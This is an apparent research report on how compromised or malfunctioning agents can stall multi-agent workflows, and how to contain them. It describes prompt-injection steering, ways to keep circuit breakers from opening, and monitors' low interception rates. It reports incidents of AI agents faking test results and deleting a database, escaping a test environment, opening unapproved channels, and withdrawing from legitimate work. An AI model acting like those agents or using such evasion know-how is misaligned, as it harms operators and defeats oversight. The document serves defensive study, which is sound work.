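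Only T4 is wholly about availability. OWASP considers agents more exposed to overload than other language-model applications because they can start tasks, create further processes and involve other agents without a person watching. It warns of exponential growth in resource use, which goes beyond the measurements, where use rose by large multiples until it reached a cap on calls or tokens. The four scenarios under T4 describe an attacker who feeds work into the system, whereas a compromised agent creates the extra work from inside.

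T13 mentions compromised agents, and its longer description includes denial of service among their aims. But a steered agent need not operate "outside normal monitoring boundaries". If the invoice company's verification agent took nine minutes per check instead of one, it would still send its usual messages to the usual recipient. The scenario closest to contagious blocking is an "infectious backdoor", in which one agent's output carries malicious logic to the agents that read it. In that scenario, the agents approve bad transactions but the work continues.

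T9 mostly covers the theft or forgery of credentials, although its full title includes "Agent Identity Compromise". None of its six scenarios describes an attack meant to stop work. The scenarios under T12 are closer to the experiments. Their artificial disagreements resemble the single dissenter that kept groups of agents from agreeing in Berdoz and colleagues' study. No scenario under T12, T13 or T14 covers the simplest case, in which the only agent responsible for a step returns nothing or rejects everything.

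OWASP released a shorter list at the same time, which Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario summarise in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. None of its ten headings mentions the use of resources. The nearest is ASI08, cascading failures, which they describe as "False signals cascaded through automated pipelines with escalating impact." Unlike T4, this entry covers how a fault in one agent reaches the others. But a false signal harms correctness first, and an agent that stalls may send no signal at all.

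OWASP includes excessive resource use, as "unbounded consumption", in a separate list for language-model applications in general. The entry ranked tenth in the 2025 list and, according to Capstone Technologies Group's *AI Agents Trigger Runaway Costs for Enterprises Running Automated Workflows*, sixth in the 2026 list. A security team that consulted only the agent Top 10 could therefore overlook the attack's costs.

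### Microsoft's taxonomy and its update

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find weaknesses, published its own taxonomy of agent failures in April 2025. The team based it on interviews with practitioners, threat modelling with other companies and its own early experience. The failures it considered new to agents included agent compromise, impersonation and manipulation of an agent's flow of work.

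In Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, the team adds seven categories after a year of testing deployed systems:

- compromise of the plug-ins, templates and tools an agent depends on
- redirection of an agent's goal
- false claims of rights by one agent to another
- visual attacks on agents that operate graphical interfaces
- contamination of a long session by material introduced early on
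- abuse of plug-ins and the Model Context Protocol
- disclosure of an agent's internal design

The seven describe ways to gain control, rights or information, and none is mainly about availability. Most could still be a first step towards denial of service. For example, disclosed information could show an attacker which agent in a workflow has no substitute.

The testers succeeded most often by getting around human approval. Instructions hidden in outside content and poisoned memory also worked frequently, often in combination. The serious outcomes that Microsoft describes are exfiltration (copying data out) and lateral movement (using one system to reach the next). The summary mentions no attempt to halt or slow a workflow, but this doesn't show that attacks on availability are rare or difficult. People who test a system in daily use have good reason not to stop it, so this threat could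 be missing from the findings because nobody tested it.

### How much the lists prove

The lists are good evidence that experienced people consider each part of the attack plausible, but much weaker evidence of how often any part happens. Sotiropoulos and colleagues report that hundreds of contributors worked on the OWASP Top 10, with reviewers from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Alan Turing Institute and several large companies. A company can use the lists to check that it has considered each route.

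Most of OWASP's scenarios are hypothetical. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that the ten risks "are not theoretical", and they name a real incident or demonstrated exploit for six of them. They name none for cascading failures or insecure communication between agents, the two entries most concerned with how agents affect one another. Microsoft draws on real tests, but its summary describes frequencies as "high" or "very high" and gives no counts.

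The lists are not independent, so agreement between them adds little evidence. According to Sotiropoulos and colleagues, the Microsoft taxonomy refers to OWASP's threat guide. Two leaders of Microsoft's AI Red Team also sat on the expert board that reviewed the OWASP Top 10.

Which heading an incident goes under also depends on judgement. In one incident, a coding agent from Replit created a fake database, deleted the real one and produced false test results to cover the failure. OWASP's threat guide puts this under supply-chain attacks, while the Top 10 announcement uses it as its example of a rogue agent. The guide also puts an attack on Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q, under supply-chain attacks, but the announcement puts it under tool misuse. Both lists sort threats mainly by how they start, so anyone counting denial-of-service cases would have to check every category.

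Expert concern can also be misplaced. The March edition of *AI risk and resilience* (2026), from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, describes a company whose leaders worried that attackers would steal their model or poison its training data. The company's application sent requests to somebody else's model, so it had no model to steal or training data to poison. Mandiant found that the real weaknesses were usually basic design flaws, such as storing chatbot conversations in users' browser history. An operator of a small workflow could make the same mistake by preparing for contagious blocking while letting an agent make unlimited paid calls.

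### An accounting agent that ran away

The September edition of Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) includes a case of that second kind. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* reports that an accounting agent, with no attacker involved, went into a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive calls to other software in under an hour. The calls cost about $50,000 and disrupted business transactions in progress.

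The agent was making at least 250 calls a minute, each costing a little over three dollars. At the invoice company's rate of $20 a day, $50,000 would cover nearly seven years of verification. A company that reviewed its costs once a day would have noticed only after the money was spent.

Churchill (2026), writing for a company that runs its own agents, gives more detail in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. The agent's job was to resolve discrepancies in the ledger of a global financial-services provider. When its record-formatting tool failed on a corrupted empty value, the agent repeatedly tried to correct the record. Churchill adds that the agent could write directly to billing databases, which would explain how a loop could disrupt live transactions as well as waste money.

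The sequence resembles the retry calculation for the invoice company. The corrupted value would have failed on every retry, so the case confirms that a persistent fault in one record can cause resource exhaustion in a working business. It also suggests that an attacker might not need a hidden instruction. Someone able to put a damaged record where such an agent would read it could have caused the same loop, and a filter for malicious instructions would not have detected it.

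Testers would have had a good chance of finding the problem by deliberately supplying broken records, as software testers have long done with ordinary programs. Churchill therefore goes too far in arguing that, because nobody attacked the agent, no amount of adversarial testing would have caught the problem.

The case is weaker evidence about multi-agent workflows because Help Net Security and Churchill describe a single agent, and neither reports how many transactions it disrupted, for how long, or whether other agents were waiting for it.

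### Agents open to twenty researchers

The most detailed study of agents in realistic conditions is *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026). The team, led from Northeastern University, ran six agents on OpenClaw, four using Kimi K2.5 and two using Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine with storage that lasted between sessions, and could exchange messages by email and Discord. The agents could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own instructions.

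Each agent had an owner who set it up and controlled it. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail, and most of them did not own the agent they were talking to. Shapira and colleagues then wrote up eleven cases, several of which concern availability. They wanted to find out which failures can occur and did not estimate how often each one does.

**Attempts to make agents loop.** The researchers tried four ways of getting agents to loop. In the first, an agent called Ash watched its files for changes and stopped after about three minutes. In the second, Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. In the third, an agent called Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself, but the exchange ended on its own after about six minutes. In the fourth, a researcher asked Ash and Flux to keep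 responding to each other. They continued for at least nine days, during which they designed a protocol for coordinating their work and Flux set up a scheduled task to check for new messages indefinitely.

The nine-day conversation used about 60,000 tokens, roughly as many as the tool-call attack in *Beyond Max Tokens* caused in a single request. The agents had no rule for ending the exchange, but they did little damage because they ran slowly. The accounting agent did much more damage in an hour. To judge how harmful a loop is, an operator would therefore need to know its rate of calls and the cost of each call, as well as how long it ran.

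A false alarm prompted this experiment. The agents had been answering one another at length, and their owner panicked and shut Flux down. It later emerged that a person had been prompting them every few messages to continue. The owner's reaction took Flux out of service although nobody had attacked it, much as an account lockout can shut out the account's own user.

A researcher asked two agents she did not own, Doug and Mira, to remember all their conversations with her. Each started a file that grew with every exchange. She then sent emails with attachments of about ten megabytes, and after around ten of them the owner confirmed that the email server had stopped working. The agents did not warn the owner about the growing storage. Filling a mailbox with large attachments is a fairly classic attack that also works against people, and the study does not separate the agents' contribution from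 the effect of the attachments. The growing files are more specific to agents, but the researchers stopped before finding out whether the files alone would cause an outage.

**An agent persuaded to withdraw.** The agent Ash had published the names of six researchers without their consent. One of them complained and rejected each remedy as inadequate, so Ash conceded more each time. It removed names from its stored memory and finally agreed to leave the chat server. It then refused to respond to users who had no part in the dispute. Shapira and colleagues call this a self-imposed denial of service.

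The denial was only partial, because Ash could not ignore messages. It announced more than a dozen times that it would stop responding, but answered whenever somebody new addressed it. After more than an hour, its owner told it to stay, and it agreed at once. Still, this case comes closest to a compromised agent in the strict sense, because an outsider with no special rights steered an agent with a valid identity into giving up its work. It also fits the finding by He and colleagues that agents are easy to persuade to refuse.

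**An agent disabled its own email tool.** In another case, a researcher asked Ash to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting single emails, so with the researcher's approval it reset its whole local email setup. It lost access to its mail, and the owner had to reinstall the setup by hand, but the secret was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

All of these failures began with a person's request, and none involved a compromised agent that stopped others from working. No other agents were waiting for Ash's results when it withdrew. If it had been the invoice company's verification agent, an hour's silence would have delayed payment of about 17 invoices, assuming they arrived evenly around the clock. The study used an early version of agent software that often failed for ordinary reasons, such as scheduled tasks that didn't run. Other systems with tighter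 permissions might resist some of these requests, but permissions don't provide a rule for ending conversations.

### Attackers who already control agents

Criminals have taken control of agents in companies, mostly for theft. In one case from Mandiant's September report, an attacker broke into a software provider and hijacked a developer's active session with an AI coding assistant. The assistant recommended a package that the attacker had poisoned. After the developer accepted, the attacker used the session to steal credentials and release a worm, a program that copies itself, into about 100 internal code repositories. The worm collected secrets and source code.

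This attacker controlled a trusted agent and had a way to spread from it, as a denial-of-service attack requires, but used both for a different purpose. The worm also spread through code repositories rather than messages between agents, so it doesn't show that contagious blocking works in practice. Mandiant describes another group, UNC6780, that used prompt injection against coding assistants and AI security scanners. Like the invoice company's verification agent, a scanner gives a verdict that other work may depend on. An attacker who can manipulate a scanner's output might make it reject safe code as well as approve dangerous code, but Mandiant reports no case of a scanner being made to reject safe code.

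The Amazon Q incident came closest to a deliberate attack on availability. According to OWASP, an attacker added an instruction to the code repository for Amazon's coding assistant, telling the agent to wipe the user's system to "a near-factory state". Amazon unknowingly published the altered version, which reached thousands of developers before anyone caught it. The instruction did not run as intended. If it had, it would have destroyed developers' work and tools, though each agent would have damaged its own user's machine rather than a job shared by several agents.

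Criminals have also run up large bills with stolen credentials, a practice researchers call LLMjacking. According to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026), Google and Mandiant found that some victims were charged over $100,000 in a day, and some up to $1 million before the attackers lost access. One attacker ran up a bill of nearly $1 million by making more than 500,000 model calls in less than eight hours. That rate, over 62,500 calls an hour, is about four times the accounting agent's.

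These attackers want to resell the access. One service offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month, and Google's researchers believe it could make a profit at that price only by using stolen keys. In one case, the attacker used up the victim's quotas to serve paying customers, so any of the victim's agents that relied on those quotas could have run out of calls. Help Net Security does not report whether that happened. Cancelling a stolen key ends the theft, but it also stops every legitimate agent that uses the same key.

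LLMjacking shows that outsiders can gain access to the paid resources a workflow depends on, and that victims may not notice until the costs are very large, although these attacks involve no steered agent.

### Why a malicious case might stay hidden

None of these incidents is a confirmed case of someone steering one agent to stop a shared job. Such an attack may have happened without becoming public, because it could look like an ordinary malfunction. In Malla and Siby's tests, the operator would usually have seen only a software error. The logs would show a legitimate agent doing its normal job slowly or badly, and the first people to notice might be suppliers asking about late payments.

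The people who could trace a high bill to an agent's behaviour often work in different departments. In TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?*, Jyotika Singh of the security company Forcepoint observes that security teams rarely watch cloud bills and finance teams rarely examine how agents behave. Forcepoint also found that excessive consumption is hard to detect, partly because it needs no attacker. The company sells security products, so it has an interest in the problem, but Mandiant's March report supports the general point. Mandiant found that security teams did not know where to start with AI and often did not understand which behaviour to monitor. It also found that registers of AI applications and their dependencies generally did not exist. A company without such a register may not know which agents were waiting for the one that failed.

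Even a well-equipped company can take days to trace an agent's actions. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped their test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Mondaq's *OpenAI's Second Agent Incident Expands The Conversation*, the escape happened around 9 July, but OpenAI's staff connected the intrusion to their tests only on the weekend of 18 July, when they found evidence in system logs. They told Hugging Face on 20 July, after it had already reported the break-in to the FBI. A slow agent leaves fewer obvious traces than an intrusion, so finding the cause could take even longer.

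How a company classifies an incident also affects whether the public hears about it. Global Security Mag's *Der von OpenAI nicht offengelegte Vorfall mit Agenten ist ein Zugangsproblem* comments on another OpenAI incident, in which agents set up a lasting communication channel that nobody had approved. OpenAI at first treated it as a fault in the model's behaviour, not a security incident, and the public learned of it only when researchers published their findings. An operator could similarly record a compromised agent as a bug, restart it and close the ticket. If no data leaked and the payments eventually went through, the company would have little reason to publish anything.

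But the shortage of cases could also reflect what attackers want. They can sell data and model access, but an attacker who blocks a company's invoices earns nothing unless the company pays to end the attack. The attackers in Mandiant's cases took what they could sell. There were also few targets, since Reid and colleagues found that coordinated groups of agents were rare. Attackers may become more interested as companies rely on such workflows for more time-sensitive work, since a company that cannot pay its suppliers is more likely to pay to end an outage.

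## Defences that contain a compromised agent

An operator can limit the damage from a compromised agent before finding out which agent it is, or whether there is one at all. The limits have to hold even if the agent tries to get round them. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that the company's testers could reliably defeat both instructions telling a model to avoid risky actions and a second model that judged the first. A block on outgoing network connections, enforced by ordinary software outside the model, did slow them down. Trail of Bits similarly advises building security checks into the software that passes work between agents, and designing the system so that no single agent can destabilise it.

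The table shows which of the three mechanisms each control affects, and what kind of attack researchers have tested it against.

| Control | Contagious blocking | Exhaustion | Loss of a required step | Tested against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable identity, signed messages | Stops forged messages only | Stops fake agents only | No effect | Impersonation |
| Short-lived credentials, revocation | Stops new messages from the agent | Stops further spending | No effect | A compromised partner organisation |
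| Quotas, step limits, time-outs | No effect | Limits it | No effect | Inflated costs, on single agents |
| Circuit breakers | Stop it only if they open at once | Limit it | Help only with a spare | Inflated costs, on single agents |
| Separate queues and memory | Limit the spread | Protect the other agents | No effect | Few direct tests |
| Spare agent, another route, a person | No effect | Keep work going, given separate quotas | Replace the step | Mostly wrong answers and lost messages |

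### Identity and signed messages

An agent with a verifiable identity signs each message with a private key that no other agent has. The receiver checks the signature against the public key that the company registered for that agent. The check fails if somebody altered the message on the way or sent it without the key. Microsoft recommends such proof of identity for every message between agents in high-risk systems. Without it, an orchestrator may accept a message as the payment agent's just because it arrived at the point in the workflow where the payment agent normally reports.

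Signatures stop an outsider from inserting a blocking instruction between two agents. They also make it easier to trace an instruction to the agent that first sent it, if the company keeps the signed messages. But a steered verification agent still signs its messages correctly, so its blocking instructions pass the signature check. Two proposals from late 2026 show that an identity system may cover little beyond impersonation.

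Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose registering agents on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. They prove that nobody without an agent's private key can pass as that agent, as long as signatures cannot be forged and no two agents share an identifier. They also consider denial of service, but they mean an attacker who creates so many agents that they use up the system's storage and bandwidth. They propose charging a fee for every registration to counter this.

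The fee is a reasonable defence against a flood of fake agents, since an attacker must pay it for each one. An attacker who steers the invoice company's verification agent pays nothing, because the company registered that agent itself. The blockchain also uses the $3f+1$ rule to tolerate faulty computers, but this protects the register of identities, not the registered agents' work.

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, designed a system in which each organisation issues certificates to its own agents and partner organisations check those certificates. They state that their work does not cover keeping the system available under load. They simulated university offices run by agents and tried 14 attacks, most of them 75 times, on five older models such as GPT-4o mini. With all the checks on, the share of attacks stopped rose from 43% to 84%.

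The improvement came almost entirely from attacks that the checks were built for. The share of attacks stopped rose from 20% to 100% for outsiders without credentials, but only from 51% to 52% for instructions hidden in data. In the case that Nguyen and Husain call a compromised agent, somebody tells one office's agent to hand over another office's records. The system stopped 67% of these attacks, up from 44%, but they treat the change as noise because none of their checks targets that attack. The case also concerns theft, so even a real improvement would be weak evidence that the checks prevent stalled work.

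One of the checks detects some compromised agents by comparing each agent's model, tools and standing instructions with the approved versions before the agent runs. It stopped every attempt to swap the model or edit the instructions. Without the check, all the model swaps succeeded and only 27% of the instruction edits failed. It wouldn't detect a poisoned contract, because reading one doesn't change the agent's model, tools or standing instructions. The check also depends on an accurate report from the machine that runs the agent.

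All the checks together took about 174 microseconds per request, so speed is no reason to leave them out. A company needs them because it cannot remove one agent from a workflow unless it can tell that agent's messages from the other agents' messages.

### Credentials that expire

NVIDIA's testers recommend giving an agent a credential that covers a single task, lasts a short time and stops working when the task ends. OWASP gives similar advice about access to tools. Suppose the verification agent's credential allows it to read contracts and send verdicts, and expires after 15 minutes. A thief who copies the credential can use it for 15 minutes at most. Expiry does less against a steered agent, because the program that issues credentials will keep renewing the agent's credential until somebody turns renewal off. After that, even a service that never receives notice of the cancellation will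 reject the agent within 15 minutes.

Revocation, which cancels a credential early, takes time to reach everyone. In Ramil and colleagues' worked example, a revocation becomes final after about four minutes, so any trade above $10,000 has to wait about 13 minutes before it goes through. The wait gives the owner time to stop a trade by an agent that has started to misbehave. The invoice company could hold large payments for 13 minutes with little disruption. This would protect it against a steered payment agent, but not against a verification agent that withholds its verdicts, since there is no payment to cancel.

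Nguyen and Husain tested revocation only for a whole partner organisation. After revocation, the system stopped the partner's attack 93% of the time, up from 37%. They did not measure how long recovery takes. Cutting off a whole organisation also cuts off its honest agents, so the invoice company would need a separate credential for each of its six agents to remove only one.

Removing a compromised agent can leave a blocking instruction in other agents' message histories, and they may pass it on. OWASP therefore recommends isolating a rogue agent's communication history and memory along with the agent, and watching for attempts to rejoin under another identity. These are sensible extensions of ordinary security practice, but OWASP gives no test results for them.

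Short lifetimes also add a point of failure. If the program that issues credentials stops working, all six agents lose access within 15 minutes, so an attacker who cannot reach any agent might attack that program instead.

### Quotas, step limits and time-outs

A quota limits how much an agent can consume, and a step limit caps how many model or tool calls it can make for one task. Both defend against resource exhaustion, and the invoice company example shows how much protection they provide.

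Suppose the company's six agents share a provider limit of 600,000 tokens a minute. Each one-minute check costs five cents, or 100,000 tokens at *OTora*'s price of 50 cents per million input tokens. Without individual limits, a compromised verification agent could use all 600,000 tokens every minute, and the provider would refuse the other agents' requests. So the company caps each agent at 100,000 tokens a minute.

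The verification agent can now waste only its own sixth of the shared token limit. Its normal checking takes 400 minutes a day and costs $20. If it is compromised and reads at its own limit for all 1,440 minutes, it costs $72 a day, compared with up to $432 without the cap. The other five agents keep their 500,000 tokens a minute, so intake and extraction continue at full speed.

The cap limits how much the verification agent consumes, but the other agents still depend on it. The payment agent waits for verdicts that never come, so the company pays no invoices.

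The cap can also fail to limit token use, because reading a message uses tokens too. If the verification agent attached a 100,000-token contract to one reply every minute, an orchestrator that is itself an agent would use its whole allowance reading the contracts and could not hand out any work. The company can prevent this by limiting message length, or by having an ordinary program read the replies and accept only a verdict.

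Fixed shares also waste capacity. If a large batch of invoices arrives in the morning, the extraction agent may need 200,000 tokens in one minute while the payment agent uses none. Microsoft's *Kill switch and rate limiting*, a guide to controls for agents, describes a more flexible method called a token bucket. Each agent's allowance refills at a steady rate up to a maximum, so an agent that has been idle can make a burst of requests but cannot exceed the refill rate for long.

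Researchers have tested limits like these against attacks on single agents. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who controls a tool that returns long but plausible results, which the model rereads at every later call. The most expensive attacked session cost $3.40, and no harmless session cost more than 2.5 cents.

Their defence is a program that runs before each model call. It checks the length of the input, how fast the input is growing, the number of tool rounds so far and the total spent. The researchers replayed 41 recorded attacks at three levels of strictness, and the program stopped all 123 replays. Recorded attacks cannot adapt, so they also constructed seven sequences with full knowledge of the thresholds. The program stopped each one before it cost more than 10.5 cents. It also stopped 23 of 25 live attacks, and a provider's limit on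 message size stopped the other two.

Stopping an attack here means ending the session, which leaves the user's task unfinished. If the attack were on the verification agent, ending the session would save the company money, but the invoice would still go unpaid.

The limits also stopped some harmless workflows. A fixed limit on tool rounds interrupted all 60 harmless workflows of 8 to 12 steps, each at the sixth turn. When Zhang and colleagues made the limit depend on whether the history was growing, it interrupted none of them. They tested two spending limits on 24 harmless workflows, with the other controls off. Under a fixed limit of ten cents, 13 workflows succeeded. When the limit instead rose to 13 and then 16 cents as a program confirmed that the agent had reached set milestones, 22 succeeded, and the average cost rose from 9.9 to 11.3 cents. The agent's own claims about its progress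 did not count, which matters because a steered agent could make false ones.

Releasing money in stages partly answers an objection in *OTora*, which argues that fixed limits cannot resolve the problem because a tight limit cuts off long but legitimate work and a loose one leaves room for a slow attack. Staged release lets legitimate work continue without giving every task a large budget from the start. But the slow-down attack in *OTora* leaves the agent's work correct, so an agent under that attack could reach every milestone and receive the full 16 cents. The company's losses would still be capped, but it would not notice the attack.

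Per-agent limits can also miss resource use that the attacker spreads across many calls or agents. Zhou and colleagues conclude in *Beyond Max Tokens* that defences need to monitor the whole workflow, and OWASP recommends tracking the combined consumption of several agents. The simplest remedy for the nested retries that produced 64 model calls for one invoice would be to count attempts per invoice across all layers and stop at four.

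Many agent frameworks seem to lack such limits. *Token Budgets* (2026) documents 63 confirmed cases between 2023 and 2026 in which agents in real use overran their budgets. It also lists 42 entries in which maintainers acknowledged a missing limit or someone asked for one. The catalogue is a deliberate collection of failures, so it shows that the problem recurs but not how common it is. Zhang and colleagues scanned 3,830 public repositories of tool servers and related software and found visible safeguards in only 71. This is weaker evidence about agents, because the limits they propose belong in the software that runs the agent, not in the tools it calls.

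Time-outs protect the orchestrator more than the job. If the orchestrator stops waiting after three minutes, it can go on to other work, but it still has no verdict. It needs a rule for what to do next, and a circuit breaker can provide part of that rule.

### Circuit breakers between agents

A circuit breaker is a control outside the model that cuts off a component that exceeds a set limit. In ordinary distributed systems, it usually sits between a program and a service that the program calls. It counts failures and, when there are too many, blocks further calls for a while. It then lets one trial call through and restores the connection if that call succeeds.

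Suppose the orchestrator waits three minutes for each check, and its breaker opens after three failures in a row. If the verification agent stopped responding, an orchestrator without the breaker would wait three minutes on each of the day's 400 invoices, or 20 hours in total. With the breaker, it would wait nine minutes, then three more for each trial check. The invoices would remain unpaid, but the open breaker would signal that verification had failed, so the orchestrator could use another route if it had one.

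A steered agent may be able to keep the breaker from opening. If the breaker opens only after three failures in a row, the agent can ignore two invoices, answer the third and repeat this indefinitely, so that two-thirds of the payments never go out. A rule based on the share of failures, such as opening when more than a fifth of the last 50 checks fail, would catch this. It would not catch an agent that promptly rejects every invoice, unless the breaker also counts an unusual rate of rejections as a failure.

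Counting failures is also too slow for contagious blocking, because the first useless reply already carries the instruction. The orchestrator would have to discard that reply before any agent read it. Opening the breaker after a single malformed reply could help, but it would also disconnect healthy agents that made a formatting mistake.

An attacker may be able to open the breaker on an uncompromised agent. A compromised extraction agent could send records so garbled that the verification agent's checks run past three minutes. The breaker would then cut off the verification agent and leave the extraction agent connected. A breaker therefore helps only if it cuts off the right agent.

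There is test evidence for circuit breakers on cost, since Zhang and colleagues' spending limit works as one. The case for breakers between agents rests mostly on analogy with ordinary services. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a review of medical agents, calls circuit breakers and redundant paths central to containing errors that spread between agents. Microsoft's guide describes breakers that open automatically on abnormal behaviour. Nguyen and Husain, who checked Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit in October 2026, found detection rates for the toolkit's prompt-injection detector but no published benchmark of how well its enforcement layer stops attacks.

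### Separate queues and memory

Agents can harm one another through any resource they share, including the orchestrator's capacity to run tasks at the same time. Suppose the orchestrator has ten task slots, and each task occupies one until the agent replies. If the verification agent never replies and nothing times out, ten invoices fill all the slots in about 36 minutes. Intake and extraction then stop too, because the orchestrator has no free slot for their work.

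The company can prevent this by limiting verification to four slots. Engineers call such a partition a bulkhead, after the walls that keep a leak in one part of a ship. Invoices still go unpaid during the attack, but recovery is faster. After a six-hour stoppage, 100 extracted invoices are waiting. The restored verification agent checks one invoice a minute while a new one arrives every 3.6 minutes, so it clears the backlog in about two hours and 20 minutes. The case for bulkheads comes from conventional services, where the calculation is the same.

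Separating memory works against attacks like CORBA, which need the agent to process the same instruction on every turn. If the verification agent starts every invoice with an empty history, an instruction in one contract can ruin the checks only on invoices that refer to that contract. OWASP recommends isolating sessions in this way. It also suggests recording the source of every stored note and keeping snapshots, so that an operator can restore the memory to an earlier state.

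Some agents need their history to do their jobs. Zhang and colleagues tested tasks that depended on earlier results, using models from two providers. When the software deleted the history, only 2 of 12 tasks succeeded with each provider. When it compressed the history by a fixed procedure, 10 of 12 succeeded with one provider and 11 of 12 with the other. Verification can probably do without history, because each invoice is a separate job, but an agent that negotiates with a supplier over several weeks cannot.

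Trail of Bits suggests restricting what an agent can store instead. In its example, a weather assistant may remember only "Fahrenheit" or "Celsius", so its memory cannot hold an instruction. Trail of Bits also advises against cycles, in which one agent's output returns to it through others, because a failure can then reinforce itself. In the invoice star, each task and its reply form a cycle between the orchestrator and a specialist, so the practical way to break it is to allow only fixed replies.

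There is less direct evidence for isolation than for spending limits. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* reports that in the MedSentry study, groups of agents that shared a pool of information were the most vulnerable to spreading errors, while decentralised groups contained local errors. This supports giving agents separate memory, but the study compared whole group structures rather than testing memory separately, and it concerned errors in medical work, not blocking instructions.

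### A spare agent, another route or a person

If a compromised verification agent withholds its verdict, none of these controls supplies a replacement, so the company needs a second way to get one. The effect of adding a second verifier depends on how the orchestrator uses it. The table assumes that an attacker controls one verifier, that the others give correct verdicts, and that the orchestrator is a program the attacker cannot change.

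| Arrangement | Daily cost of checks | One verifier goes silent | One verifier rejects everything | One verifier approves a fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier | $20 | Payments stop | Payments stop | Company pays it |
| A second on standby | $20 | Payments continue after a time-out | Payments stop | Company pays it |
| Two, either can approve | $40 | Payments continue | Payments continue | Company pays it |
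| Two, both must approve | $40 | Payments stop | Payments stop | Company doesn't pay it |
| Three, two must approve | $60 | Payments continue | Payments continue | Company doesn't pay it |

Suppose a payment needs approval from $k$ of $n$ verifiers, and the attacker controls $f$ of them. The attacker can force an approval if $f \ge k$ and can block one if $n - f < k$. Preventing both requires $f < k \le n - f$, which is possible only if $n \ge 2f + 1$. With one compromised verifier, the minimum is three verifiers, two of which must approve.

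Two verifiers can protect against silence or against fraud, but not both. This is a problem for some common security advice. OWASP recommends requiring several agents to approve critical decisions, and Xie and colleagues list validator agents, which check other agents' work, among proposed system-wide defences. Each additional agent whose approval is required reduces the risk of fraud but also gives an attacker another agent through which to stop the work.

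The second verifier needs its own share of the token quota. Seven agents sharing 600,000 tokens a minute get about 85,700 each, so a check that needs 100,000 tokens takes 70 seconds instead of 60. The day's checks take 7.8 hours instead of 6.7, unless the company buys a larger quota. The individual caps matter more with a second verifier, because without them the compromised one could use the whole quota and leave the other unable to work.

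The spare should also run on a different model, so that one poisoned contract is less likely to mislead both. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes redundancy and consensus to handle ordinary agent failures. The case for this is stronger with accidental errors, which copies may make at different times, than with an attacker who gives every copy the same instruction.

*MAS-Shield* (2025) tested a form of redundancy against attacks. The method selects the most critical agents for small models to audit, with a fuller group audit as a further stage. The paper reports recovery in 92.5% of cases across its attack scenarios, with over 70% less auditing than existing methods, but acknowledges that a sophisticated attack could fool all the small models at once. Because the method audits what agents produce, it should do better against bad output than against an agent that produces nothing. For missing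 output, the best evidence is still the second link in *When Messages Go Wrong*, which was tested against lost messages, not an attacker.

Another route could use an ordinary program instead of an agent. The program would approve an invoice if its number, amount and bank details all match the purchase order. It cannot interpret a contract, so it would leave unusual invoices for later, but it also cannot follow an instruction hidden in an invoice. If half the invoices are routine, the company could pay 200 a day with no working verification agent. If the extraction agent is the compromised one, the program would have to get its data from another source.

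The last fallback is human review. Microsoft's testers sometimes got round human approval by sending so many requests that the reviewers stopped looking closely. Stopping the work is easier, because the attacker only has to make the reviewers fall behind. If a clerk takes five minutes per invoice, checking all 400 takes more than four eight-hour days. The company should therefore sort the invoices by due date, so that the clerk checks the most urgent first. If most suppliers allow 30 days, a few days' delay does little harm, but a system that approves urgent transfers can't wait that long.

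Suppose an attacker steers one of two verifiers so that they disagree about every invoice. The disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which verifier is at fault. The clerk's time is better spent finding the faulty verifier than checking every invoice. Checking five invoices by hand takes 25 minutes and would probably show which verifier is wrong. The company could then switch off that verifier and let the other finish the rest.

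## Tests of finding the compromised agent

A company must identify a compromised agent before removing or repairing it. Single messages are little help in an attack on availability, because healthy verification agents also sometimes reject an invoice, ask for a document again or take longer than usual. The harm comes when an agent does this with every invoice, or when other agents start to do the same. The earliest tests nevertheless looked for attacks in the text of individual messages.

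### Checks on message content

The simplest check is to have the agent's own model inspect each instruction before the agent follows it. Zhang and colleagues, whose attacks made agents loop or perform irrelevant actions, first asked the model whether each instruction could be harmful or break the provider's policy. The model flagged 84% of prompts aimed at direct harm and all of those aimed at stealing data, but none of those meant to cause loops or irrelevant actions.

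They then asked the model whether the instruction was meant to cause a malfunction. It flagged 20% of the loops, but still none of the irrelevant actions. It also flagged fewer of the openly harmful prompts, catching 43% of those aimed at direct harm and 69% of those aimed at theft. An operator would therefore need to ask both questions, and most of the disruptive instructions would still pass.

Zhou and colleagues tried three checks on CORBA, whose blocking instruction contains nothing openly harmful. In the first, a separate model scored the attack text for harm. The scores ranged from 0.004 to 0.13 across six models, compared with 0.08 to 0.33 for the older loop attack. In the second, a monitoring agent inside the workflow judged the agents' responses. It did better, but its interception rate was 7% to 23% for CORBA, compared with 42% to 79% for the older attack. The third used perplexity,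 a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, which can expose attacks containing strings of nonsense. With Llama 3 8B, perplexity was 1.95 for CORBA's text and 1.93 for ordinary text, too close to tell them apart.

A blocked agent repeats itself, but the repetition may not help a monitor with a 23% interception rate much. The messages are nearly identical, so a monitor that passes the first will probably pass the others. If each message had an independent 23% chance of being caught, the monitor would catch at least one of ten messages with a probability of 93%. Repetition may be a better clue than content, because an ordinary program can count near-identical messages without judging whether any of them is harmful. Zhou and colleagues suggest monitoring resource use instead, but leave the testing to future work.

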